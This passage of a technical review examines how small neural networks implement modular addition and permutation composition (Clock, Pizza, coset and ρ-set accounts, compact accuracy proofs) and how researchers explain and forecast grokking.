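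The gap arises mainly because the neurons' offsets are unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the distance between neighbouring offsets averages 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. If the neurons were evenly spaced with equal widths, the actual error would be under 0.1%. But the distances have a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as large as their average. Some parts of the curve have too many rectangles and others too few, so when the researchers line up the rectangles, many are far from their own neuron's offset.

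About 16 percentage points of the 70% guarantee at frequency 12 come from the imperfect doubling of offsets. The other 54 come from the positions and widths of the rectangles. With evenly spaced neurons, the same method would give about 10 points instead of 54.

In the actual network, an excess of rectangles in one place partly makes up for a shortage nearby. Random placement would not produce this much cancellation. By a rough calculation, 116 neurons with independent random offsets and equal widths would typically have an error of about 26%, five times the actual figure. The bound doesn't account for the cancellation, and Yip's team say they don't know how to compute its effect efficiently.

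The absolute-value curve repeats every half turn, so overlaying its two halves makes the rectangles narrower and tightens the bound. At frequency 12, this lowered the bound from about 86% to 70%.

The guarantee covers only the absolute-value half of the rectifier. When the researchers applied the same method to the whole rectifier, the limits were between about 80% and 95% of the integral at three frequencies and about 130% at frequency 12, which is too large to guarantee anything there. The calculation also leaves out several smaller terms, including the neurons' biases and the connections that bypass them. It therefore supports the integration account of the neurons but doesn't guarantee that the network adds any particular pair correctly.

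No later paper seems to have tightened these bounds. The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* concerns a constructed network of unlimited width, and the exact result in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* requires perfectly balanced offsets and squaring neurons. Neither bounds the error of a particular trained network with rectifiers. Yip's team expect that a full description of a Pizza network that is short enough to check quickly would have to include an offset and a width for every neuron. For 512 neurons, that is about 1,000 numbers, whereas the Pizza formula for the same network needs four frequencies and their strengths.

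### Replication in 151 networks

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with the same settings but different random seeds to find out whether the main network was typical. The seed determined both the starting weights and which pairs were used for training.

In 100 of the networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, except neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512, and the remaining 24 had ten or more. The researchers continued with the first 100 networks. In 78 of these, the input and output offsets closely followed a linear relationship at every key frequency.

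Evenly spaced offsets were less common. Only 54 of the 100 networks met the researchers' standard, which required the average distance between neighbouring offsets to exceed the standard deviation of those distances. This standard is lenient, because the two would be about equal for independent random offsets.

The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, counted separately for each network. For 295 of them (82%), all the measured integration errors were below 0.1. The median guarantee for these 295 was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound that treats the whole integral as error. The median guarantee is therefore 47% of the integral's average size, slightly better than at any frequency in the main network. The correction was also common, as the second-largest wave had twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons.

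These results show that the main network was not an isolated case, but the 82% comes from a selected group. The researchers did not report integration errors for the 51 networks with mismatched neurons, and they calculated the median guarantee only where the measured errors were low. In the other 63 combinations, at least one error was 0.1 or more, even though the networks had trained long enough to add every pair correctly. The Pizza formula does not distinguish those 63 from the 295 with low errors, so telling them apart requires examining the neurons' weights.

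## Do the predictions carry over to other groups?

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. If networks use waves to add because of something general about groups, we should be able to predict from the addition algorithm how they handle other group operations. Researchers have tested this mainly on permutations. Three teams studied the same kind of network there and explained it in three different ways.

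### Permutations, cosets and irreps

A permutation rearranges the objects in a fixed number of positions. Three positions allow six permutations, which form the group S3. The product ab means applying b first and then a. The order matters, unlike in addition. If a swaps positions 1 and 2, and b swaps positions 2 and 3, then ab moves the object in position 1 to position 2, while ba moves it to position 3.

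A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S3, the two permutations that leave position 3 alone form a subgroup. One changes nothing, and the other swaps positions 1 and 2. A subgroup divides the whole group into sets of equal size, called cosets. Sorting the six permutations by where they send the object in position 3 gives three cosets with two permutations each. Sorting them by which object they bring to position 3 gives a second division into three cosets of the same subgroup.

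Addition modulo 6 also has cosets, such as {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. But the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, so addition modulo a prime has only trivial cosets, namely the single numbers and the whole set.

One can also write a group's elements as matrices that multiply the way the elements combine. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, each permutation in S3 rotates or reflects the triangle, so a 2 × 2 matrix can represent it. These matrices form an irreducible representation, or irrep, because they do not split into smaller representations. S3 has two other irreps, both of dimension 1. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations, which take an even number of swaps to build, and −1 to odd ones.

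For modular addition, the irreps are the rotations that Clock uses, one for each frequency. At frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation by the angle w_k a, and multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. The rotation matrix for a + b − c has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock logit. The Clock formula is therefore a special case of a formula that works for any finite group.

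### Composition by matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed this more general formula. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) that an irrep ρ assigns to a and b, and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which is the case when c = ab.

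Their main network worked on S5, the group of 120 permutations of five positions. It had separate embeddings for a and b, one layer of 128 rectifier neurons and no attention. S5 has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The network used two of them, the sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep.

The trace of the standard irrep is the number of positions where c agrees with the right answer, minus 1. The formula therefore predicts which wrong answers will score highest. The table below weights the two traces by their correlations with the network's logits (0.767 for the standard irrep and 0.509 for the sign irrep).

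| How c differs from the right answer | Number of such answers | Standard trace | Sign trace | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Three positions rotated | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four positions rotated | 30 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Five positions rotated | 24 | −1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Three rotated, two swapped | 20 | −1 | −1 | −1.3 |

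With the standard irrep alone, the highest-scoring wrong answers would be the ten that are one swap away from the correct answer. The sign irrep lowers their scores, so the formula predicts that the highest-scoring wrong answers are the 20 that differ from the correct answer by a rotation of three positions. This prediction doesn't follow from the fact that the network composes permutations correctly.

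The two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. As with the Clock formula, replacing the logits with the fitted formula lowered the loss, here by 70%. Removing the sign trace from the logits raised the loss only to 0.0006, while removing the standard trace raised it to 7.23, well above the 4.79 from guessing uniformly among 120 answers. This difference follows from the formula, because the standard irrep alone can identify the right answer, whereas the sign irrep only narrows it down to 60 candidates.

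Chughtai and colleagues found similar results in transformers and in attention-free networks trained on seven groups, including two cyclic groups, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and S6. They could also recover the matrix ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons with a linear change of coordinates.

But they did not explain how rectifiers multiply matrices. In the 119 neurons that served the standard irrep, the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for about 77% of the variance, and the entries of the product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11%. The product is present and the logits depend on it, but this doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices to get it, since another procedure could leave the same quantities in the neurons.

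### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and came to a different conclusion. Before the rectifier, the inputs each neuron received from a and from b each took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

One example is a neuron that tests whether ab moves the object in position 5 to position 1. The permutation b moves that object to some position j, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for j = 1 to 5. The permutation a moves the object in some position i to position 1, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for i = 1 to 5. The two values sum to zero exactly when i = j, which is when ab moves the object in position 5 to position 1.

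A rectifier also outputs zero when the total is negative, so one neuron is not enough. Of the 25 combinations of i and j, five give a total of zero, ten give a positive total and ten give a negative total, so ab has the tested property in only a third of the cases where the neuron outputs zero. A second neuron with reversed signs is active when the total is negative. If either neuron is active, ab does not have the property, and their outgoing weights can lower the scores of the 24 answers that do. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting position and destination, are enough to identify any permutation in S5.

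Stander and colleagues compared the variance of each neuron's input within cosets with its overall variance. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, more than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those had a ratio below one in a million. Removing the neurons that did not meet this standard left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

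The coset account also explains why the trace formula fits the logits. A network that counts the tests that both c and ab pass is counting the positions where they agree, and for the standard irrep that count is the trace plus 1. The fit to the logits therefore can't show whether the network uses this procedure or matrix multiplication.

Other evidence favoured cosets. The outgoing weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons tied to different subgroups of the same type, even though those neurons often shared an irrep. Stander and colleagues also found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep, where the matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. McCracken and colleagues later described this work as refuting the claim that networks trained on different groups all use the matrix algorithm.

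However, the coset account leaves several things open. It doesn't explain why the values are as far apart as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Five nearly equal values would also cancel in the right places, but a neuron with those values would hardly respond to anything. The account specifies only that the outgoing weights should be lower for some answers than for others. Wu and colleagues also point out that it omits the constant, often large, that the network adds to each logit. And it doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single irrep, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

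### Irreps that permute a set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found structure that connects the two accounts. In the triangle example, the matrices of the two-dimensional irrep act on the whole plane but only permute the triangle's three corners. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes in this way. For the standard irrep of S5, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

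Vectors recovered from the weights of trained networks formed such sets. Those from a network trained on S4 formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and those from a network trained on A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five positions, formed the corners of an icosahedron.

A ρ-set explains both properties that the earlier teams had found in neurons. A neuron's input from b depends only on where ρ(b) sends one vector of the set. That input is built from the entries of an irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also the same for all permutations that send the vector to the same place, and those permutations form a coset. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a neuron's input is built from one irrep and is constant on cosets, it must come from a ρ-set.

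The account also describes how the neurons work together. In its basic form, it has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the set, and four rules:

1. A fixed direction, the same for every neuron, assigns a value to each vector. For S3, the three corners could have the values 1, 0 and −1.
2. For the pair of corners (i, j), the neuron subtracts the value of the corner to which b sends j from the value of the corner that a sends to i.
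3. The rectifier sets negative results to zero.
4. The outgoing weight for c is −1 if c sends j to i. For S3, it is ½ otherwise, and for the standard irrep of S5 it is ¼.

The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example follow the second rule, but the ρ-set account requires all 25 neurons to use the same five values.

For S3, adding up the nine neurons gives the right answer, ab, a score of 2. Two of the answers that differ from ab by one swap score 0.5, and the other three wrong answers score −1. The right answer scores highest because a neuron outputs zero whenever ab sends j to i, so the neurons that would lower ab's score contribute nothing.

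The six scores are the same for every pair (a, b), but which answer gets which score depends on the pair. This corresponds to Clock's constant margin. The score of c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

The ρ-set and trace formulas predict different scores for wrong answers. The trace formula gives 0 to each of the three answers that are one swap away from the correct one, while the ρ-set formula gives them 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which average to 0. Such differences may account for some of the 15% of variance that the traces left unexplained in Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network.

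### Which irreps do networks learn?

Networks trained on the same group with different random seeds learned different irreps. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to tend to learn low-dimensional irreps. For S5, they predicted that networks would learn irreps of at most four dimensions and choose arbitrarily between the two four-dimensional ones. Neither prediction held across 50 networks. Some networks learned five-dimensional irreps, and the standard irrep appeared much more often than the other four-dimensional one, which is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign.

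Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the smallest ρ-set. For the standard irrep, this set has five vectors. In the sign-standard irrep, an odd permutation sends each of the five to the opposite of one of the five, so the set must also include the opposites, for a total of ten. The circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so the standard irrep takes at least 25 neurons and the sign-standard irrep at least 100.

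| Irrep of S5 | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed | How often 50 networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (dimension 4) | 5 | 25 | Often |
| First of dimension 5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Sign-standard (dimension 4) | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Second of dimension 5 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

Wu and colleagues give 12 as the size of the smallest set for the second five-dimensional irrep, but their list of permutation representations includes one of size 10. The sign irrep is a special case that needs only two neurons, and networks learned it often and early.

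This explanation accounts for the extremes of the table well, but the middle less well. The six-dimensional irrep needs a circuit of 400 neurons and the network has only 128, which is a good reason for that irrep never to appear. Wu and colleagues say that the order of ρ-set sizes matches the order of the frequencies, but Chughtai and colleagues describe the three middle irreps as learned about equally often, even though one needs 36 neurons and the other two need 100.

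If the number of neurons is what matters, wider networks should also more often learn the irreps that need many neurons. Chughtai and colleagues varied the number of neurons from 32 to 256 and noticed no clear effect on which irreps the networks learned, though they sometimes saw a small network drop the sign irrep late in training, freeing capacity for a larger one. Wu and colleagues had already seen the published frequencies when they proposed their explanation, so it was fitted to known results. Measuring the frequencies at several widths would be a fairer test.

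### What each account can guarantee

Wu and colleagues also compared the coset and ρ-set accounts by using each to construct compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy based on a network's weights. They trained 100 networks on S5. The networks' mean accuracy over all 14,400 input pairs was 100%, and running those pairs took 2.20 seconds per network.

The coset-based proofs gave a lower bound of 0% on every network's accuracy. The ρ-set proofs gave an average lower bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds. They are faster than the exhaustive check because the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. This advantage should grow with the size of the group, since the work grows with the square of the number of elements for the ρ-set proof and with the cube for the exhaustive check.

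The 0.75 seconds do not include the time spent finding the ρ-sets in the weights. Wu and colleagues automated that step, but the automation was fragile, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the result that gave the best guarantee. The guarantees hold however one finds the explanation, but once that time is counted, exhaustive testing was probably the quicker way to establish the accuracy of these networks.

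The guarantees also varied widely around the average of 50.4%. The ρ-set proofs guaranteed at least 95% in 45 of the 100 networks, and 0% in roughly half. The researchers inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fitted the account, with a mean guarantee of 91.7%.

The other 45 networks deviated in one or both of two ways. In some, the fixed direction differed between neurons. The scores may then differ between input pairs, so a single run no longer gives the margin for every pair. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training settled on a worse solution.

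In other networks, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. These networks were also accurate, so something else must make up for the missing neurons. Wu and colleagues speculate that the networks approximate the full sum, much as the Pizza networks of Yip and colleagues use unevenly spaced neurons to approximate an integral. Deviations were somewhat more common for S4, where 48% of networks did not fit, and much more common for A5, where 78% did not.

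All 100 S5 networks had neurons built from one irrep and constant on cosets, so all of them would have counted as explained by the standards of the two earlier papers. The failed proofs led the researchers to the networks whose neurons did not combine as expected.

The 0% guarantee from cosets is much weaker evidence against the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also trained networks without the added constants that the account omits, but the guarantee remained 0%. This result shows that the coset account doesn't fully describe how the network reaches its answers. Its claims about individual neurons could still be true, and the ρ-set account implies that they are.

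### Interventions that could not tell the accounts apart

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering their networks, and the results matched its predictions. Wu and colleagues then made the same alterations to networks trained to add modulo 53. They got similar results, even though 53 is prime and the group therefore has no cosets to use.

| Alteration | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
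|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the rectifier with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues expected swapping the embeddings to hurt the network's performance because the embeddings encode different kinds of cosets. But each embedding also feeds its own set of weights, so a swap gives those weights vectors they were not trained on. This mismatch makes the network fail even in modular addition, where a + b and b + a are equal.

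The results for the signs and the absolute value have a common cause. In both kinds of network, as in the one trained modulo 23, only the absolute-value half of the rectifier matters, because the other half cancels across the neurons. Reversing both signs leaves the absolute value unchanged. Reversing one sign turns a sum into a difference, which in modular addition turns each wave in the logits upside down. The right answer then gets the lowest score instead of the highest, so accuracy falls to 0% rather than to the level of guessing.

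Replacing the rectifier with the absolute value roughly doubles the logits, which in an already accurate network approximately squares the small probabilities of the wrong answers. In the S5 networks, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth. Stander and colleagues called this drop a strange property that the matrix account does not predict. The drop counts against an account that omits how the network uses its rectifiers, but it isn't specific to cosets.

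Stander and colleagues interpret the noise results as evidence that neurons use zero as the threshold for coset membership. But noise with a positive mean switches on neurons that should be silent, which probably harms many networks that depend on silent neurons, whether or not the silence represents coset membership.

These interventions could have refuted the coset account but did not, which gives it some support. The support is weak because networks that add modulo 53 pass the same tests, even though the account is known to be false for them. Repeating an intervention on a network like this is an easy way to find out how strongly a successful prediction supports an explanation.

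### Multiplication and the choice of basis

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that modular multiplication also follows the pattern of a few key frequencies once the numbers are reordered. According to Nguyen, Doshi and colleagues and Furuta and colleagues (both 2024) found that it required waves of every frequency because they looked for waves with the numbers in the wrong order.

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication, and they are all powers of a suitable base. For p = 7, the base 3 works, since its powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. The exponent that gives a number is its discrete logarithm.

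| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm, base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wave of frequency 1 in the logarithm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

You can multiply two numbers modulo 7 by adding their logarithms modulo 6. For 2 × 4, the logarithms are 2 and 4, which add up to 6, or 0 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 0 is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

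The last row of the table looks irregular because the columns are in numerical order. Sorted by logarithm, the values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which form a single smooth cycle. So a network that multiplies using a few waves in the logarithm will appear to use many frequencies if a researcher analyses its embedding in numerical order.

Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the architecture and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. With the inputs in numerical order, no frequency stood out in the embedding. When they were sorted by logarithm, only frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. The embedding's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates, was 0.07 in numerical order and 0.58 in logarithmic order. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their strength at a single frequency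 in logarithmic order, compared with none in numerical order.

We could have predicted this before training from Chughtai and colleagues' general claim, because multiplication modulo 113 is a cyclic group with 112 elements, so its irreps are waves in the logarithm. The claim does not predict which four frequencies the network will use. Changing the base of the logarithm also renumbers the frequencies, but it doesn't change how many stand out.

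These four frequencies imply a further prediction that Nguyen did not report testing. Because 112 is not prime, some waves repeat in fewer than 112 steps. The waves of frequency 2, 8 and 56 each have the same value at logarithms 56 apart, which belong to the numbers c and 113 − c. Only the wave of frequency 47 distinguishes the two. If the network works as described, removing frequency 47 should make it unable to tell each product from its negative, and its accuracy should fall to about 50%. Removing frequency 56, which only separates even logarithms from odd ones, should do much less damage, because frequency 47 also separates them.

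Nguyen calls the procedure a Clock, but the evidence does not rule out a Pizza version. Both algorithms would produce a few strong frequencies in the embedding, neurons with one frequency each, and activity that depends on the sum of the logarithms. Nguyen does not report measurements of gradient symmetricity or distance irrelevance, or compare the two logit formulas.

The mechanism also appeared at ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. At p = 113, Nguyen found it in about 80% of random seeds and did not describe what the remaining networks did.

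## Did knowing the algorithm predict when a network would generalise?

The formulas so far describe fully trained networks. Someone who knows which algorithm a network will learn might also hope to watch it form during grokking and predict when accuracy on held-out pairs will jump.

### Watching the algorithm form

Nanda and colleagues devised two measures for this, both based on the network's logits at a given point in training. For each possible answer c, the logits for all pairs (a, b) make a 113 × 113 table. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 terms, each a constant, a wave in a or b, or a product of two waves. The Clock algorithm in the main network uses only 20 of these terms, four for each of the five key frequencies. These four are the products of sines and cosines in Clock's two identities.

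The *restricted loss* is the loss computed from the logits after setting every term to zero except these 20 and the constant. It shows how well the network would add if it used only the key frequencies.

The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the 20 terms. It should barely rise for a network that has memorised its training pairs, because memorised answers do not depend on any particular frequency. If that network's logits varied equally in every term, the 20 terms would account for less than 0.2% of the variance. The loss should rise much more for a network that adds with the key frequencies, even on pairs it has trained on.

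In the main network, these measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, training and held-out loss both stay flat, but the rising excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relies on the waves to answer the training pairs. Held-out accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution. If only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, accuracy improves earlier than in the intact network.

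A simple model shows how gradual changes inside a network can make its accuracy jump. Suppose that, on a held-out pair, the memorised solution adds a random amount to each of the 113 logits. The largest of the 112 amounts added to wrong answers is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the network usually gets the sum wrong until the waves give the right answer a lead of about that size. If the standard deviation is 2, the network gets most sums wrong with a lead of 2 and nearly all of them right with a lead of 10.

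### Why these measures do not give a date

Both measures start to move thousands of epochs before held-out accuracy does, but calculating them requires the five key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep or remove, so they could not have used these measures to forecast generalisation.

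Nanda and colleagues suggest a way around this in a footnote. They compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value, which they say gives broadly similar curves. This version requires knowing only that the network will use a few waves, not which ones. Researchers could therefore use it during training to detect that a generalising circuit is forming.

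We still couldn't use the warning to predict when accuracy would jump, because the algorithm doesn't specify how far the excluded loss must rise first. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no critical level from which to predict the jump. They also set the boundaries between the phases after seeing the complete curves.

The other four networks show why knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict when a network will generalise. All five had the same settings, learned the same general algorithm and finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup then happened at different times in different networks. A successful forecast for each network would have to use something that differs between them.

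### Forecasts from the cost of memorising

The excluded loss also leaves open why training strengthens a generalising circuit when memorisation already gives a low training loss. Nanda called this very surprising in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), and suggested that the network weakens its memorised solution at the same time. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed a theory of this trade-off and used it to predict new behaviour.

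A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. After a network has fitted its training pairs, it can still lower its loss by making the logits of the right answers larger. This normally requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A more efficient circuit gets larger logits for the same penalty, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the less efficient one. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

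Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training pairs. A memorising circuit has to store each additional pair, while a circuit that adds can already handle it. Memorising should therefore be more efficient only below a critical number of pairs. The strength of weight decay should not affect this number, because weight decay penalises both circuits in the same way.

Varma and colleagues drew two predictions from this. If a network that adds perfectly continues training on fewer pairs than the critical number, it should lose the ability to add, even though it has seen all those pairs before. They call this *ungrokking*. With close to the critical number of pairs, training may settle on a mixture of the two circuits, so accuracy on held-out pairs rises late and only partially, which they call *semi-grokking*.

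They tested both predictions on one-layer transformers with p = 113. For ungrokking, they trained networks on the full table and then continued training on subsets of different sizes, with different strengths of weight decay. Final accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero once the subset was small enough. As predicted, the drop came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. They also found ungrokking on other tasks.

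To test for semi-grokking, they trained ten networks at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12% to 16% of the table. At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly ended with partial accuracy, and one example reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before adding perfectly. Nanda and colleagues stopped after 40,000 epochs, so their networks trained on 10% of the pairs may not have had enough time to show either outcome.

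The ungrokking result is the stronger evidence. The theory predicted both a sharp threshold and no effect from the strength of weight decay, so its prediction could easily have failed. Near the critical number, the theory allowed either semi-grokking or one circuit dominating, so finding no semi-grokking would not have counted against the theory.

Neither prediction relies on trigonometry, and both would make sense for any task with a compact general solution. But the researchers used the recovered algorithm to test the assumption behind them. They trained networks on random answers to get purely memorising ones. To get purely generalising ones, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric terms accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the number of training pairs grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while the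 generalising networks did not.

The theory doesn't predict when a network will generalise either. Varma and colleagues note that the time needed to generalise grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, and they list the reason as an open question. They also found large differences in efficiency between random seeds. They suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others, in which case the critical number would depend on the random initialisation.

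### Weight decay and rounding errors

The theory of circuit efficiency depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without it. Varma and colleagues conclude from this that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself be biased towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay is, so grokking without weight decay would be slower but still possible.

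Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did need regularisation to generalise. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) similarly reports that two geometric measures changed steadily in runs that grokked but hardly moved from their starting values in runs without weight decay. One explanation is that nothing in training pushes a network to replace a memorised solution unless large weights are penalised.

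Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace such failures to rounding errors in the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. If the right answer's logit is about 17 higher than that of its only serious competitor, adding the competitor's exponential doesn't change the softmax sum. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0, so this training pair stops pushing the right answer's logit upwards. Once this has happened for most training pairs, the network has little left to learn from, even if a generalising circuit has begun to form. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the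 logits small.

If this is the cause, networks need regularisation partly because of how computers store numbers. Whether a network generalises might then depend on how many digits the computer keeps, even with the same data and starting weights. The Clock and Pizza formulas cannot predict this, because they describe exact arithmetic in a finished network. The two explanations are compatible, since weight decay could both favour the more efficient circuit and keep the logits within a safe range.

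### Forecasting whether a network will generalise

In the same comments, Nanda calls grokking fragile, because it occurs only with the right training settings. Finding those settings can take many long runs, so researchers have looked for early signs that a run is worth continuing.

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for an early sign of generalisation in the training loss. They trained two-layer transformers to add modulo 97 on half the pairs, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps, after filtering out slow trends, and compared this with accuracy on held-out pairs at step 10,000.

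Maps of the two quantities looked similar across the combinations of settings. In one run that generalised, accuracy on held-out pairs reached 100% after about 7,000 steps, so predicting generalisation within the first 400 steps would save a lot of computing. The method uses only the training loss and requires no knowledge of how the network adds.

However, a similarity between two maps does not yet tell us which runs to stop. The researchers did not commit to a direction in advance because, they say, either a positive or a negative correlation with generalisation could be informative. Higher learning rates also increased the oscillations without necessarily leading to generalisation. The researchers counted every network that generalised as grokking, with or without a delay, so the oscillations may indicate good settings in general.

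They instead estimated when a network would generalise by fitting the formula ar^(−γ) + b to the steps at which networks generalised, where r is the share of pairs used in training. The formula gives a finite time for any amount of data. But according to Varma and colleagues, a network trained on fewer pairs than the critical number should never generalise, so the formula should fail for small training sets.

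*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) forecasts which network sizes will consistently show grokking, based on how long networks take to memorise and to generalise. Its extrapolated formulas predicted that this range of sizes would narrow as p increased. The range did narrow, and for p = 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed a delay in all ten seeds.

### How accurately can researchers forecast the date?

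Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, forecast during training how much longer a network will take to generalise. They measure how evenly the variation in the vectors that reach the output matrix is spread over the available directions. This measure, the normalised spectral entropy, is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. A network that used 10 of 128 directions equally, as a Clock network with five frequencies might, would score about 0.47.

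In ten one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the pairs for p = 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 by the time they generalised, at step 14,360 on average. The researchers fitted the formula

remaining steps = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

which gives about 13,300 steps at an entropy of 0.78 and about 4,700 at 0.70. They then tested this approach by fitting the formula to nine networks and forecasting the tenth.

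The reported average error of 3.21% is for forecasts made one step before the network generalised, when always predicting "the next step" would have an error of almost zero. The reported error first fell below 20% about 12,000 steps in advance. That early in training, the formula gives roughly the average time for all networks, which is already within 20% of the actual time for many of them.

Their estimate of the uncertainty is more informative. For an individual run, the 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either side of the forecast. From the spread they report between seeds, I estimate

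 that always forecasting the average would give about 8,000 steps either side, so the entropy makes the forecast only modestly sharper.

The entropy can be measured without knowing the algorithm, but knowing the algorithm helps to interpret it. In five networks, the entropy fell as the main directions came to follow waves in a + b, with a correlation of −0.82 before generalisation. The entropy also fell in plain networks without attention, but these did not generalise. Their directions scored about 0.05 for matching the waves, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.62 in the transformers when they generalised. Someone who knew to look for waves could therefore have recognised that the fall in entropy was misleading. Truong and colleagues attribute this failure to the architecture, but other researchers have trained plain networks that add with waves, so the training settings may be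 responsible.

The same group also proposed a forecast that one can make earlier, when the network has just memorised its training pairs. In Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay is the time that weight decay needs to shrink the large weights of a memorising network to the smaller ones of a generalising network. Since weight decay removes a fixed fraction at each step, the delay should be proportional to

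(1/ηλ) × ln(squared size of the weights after memorising / squared size after generalising)

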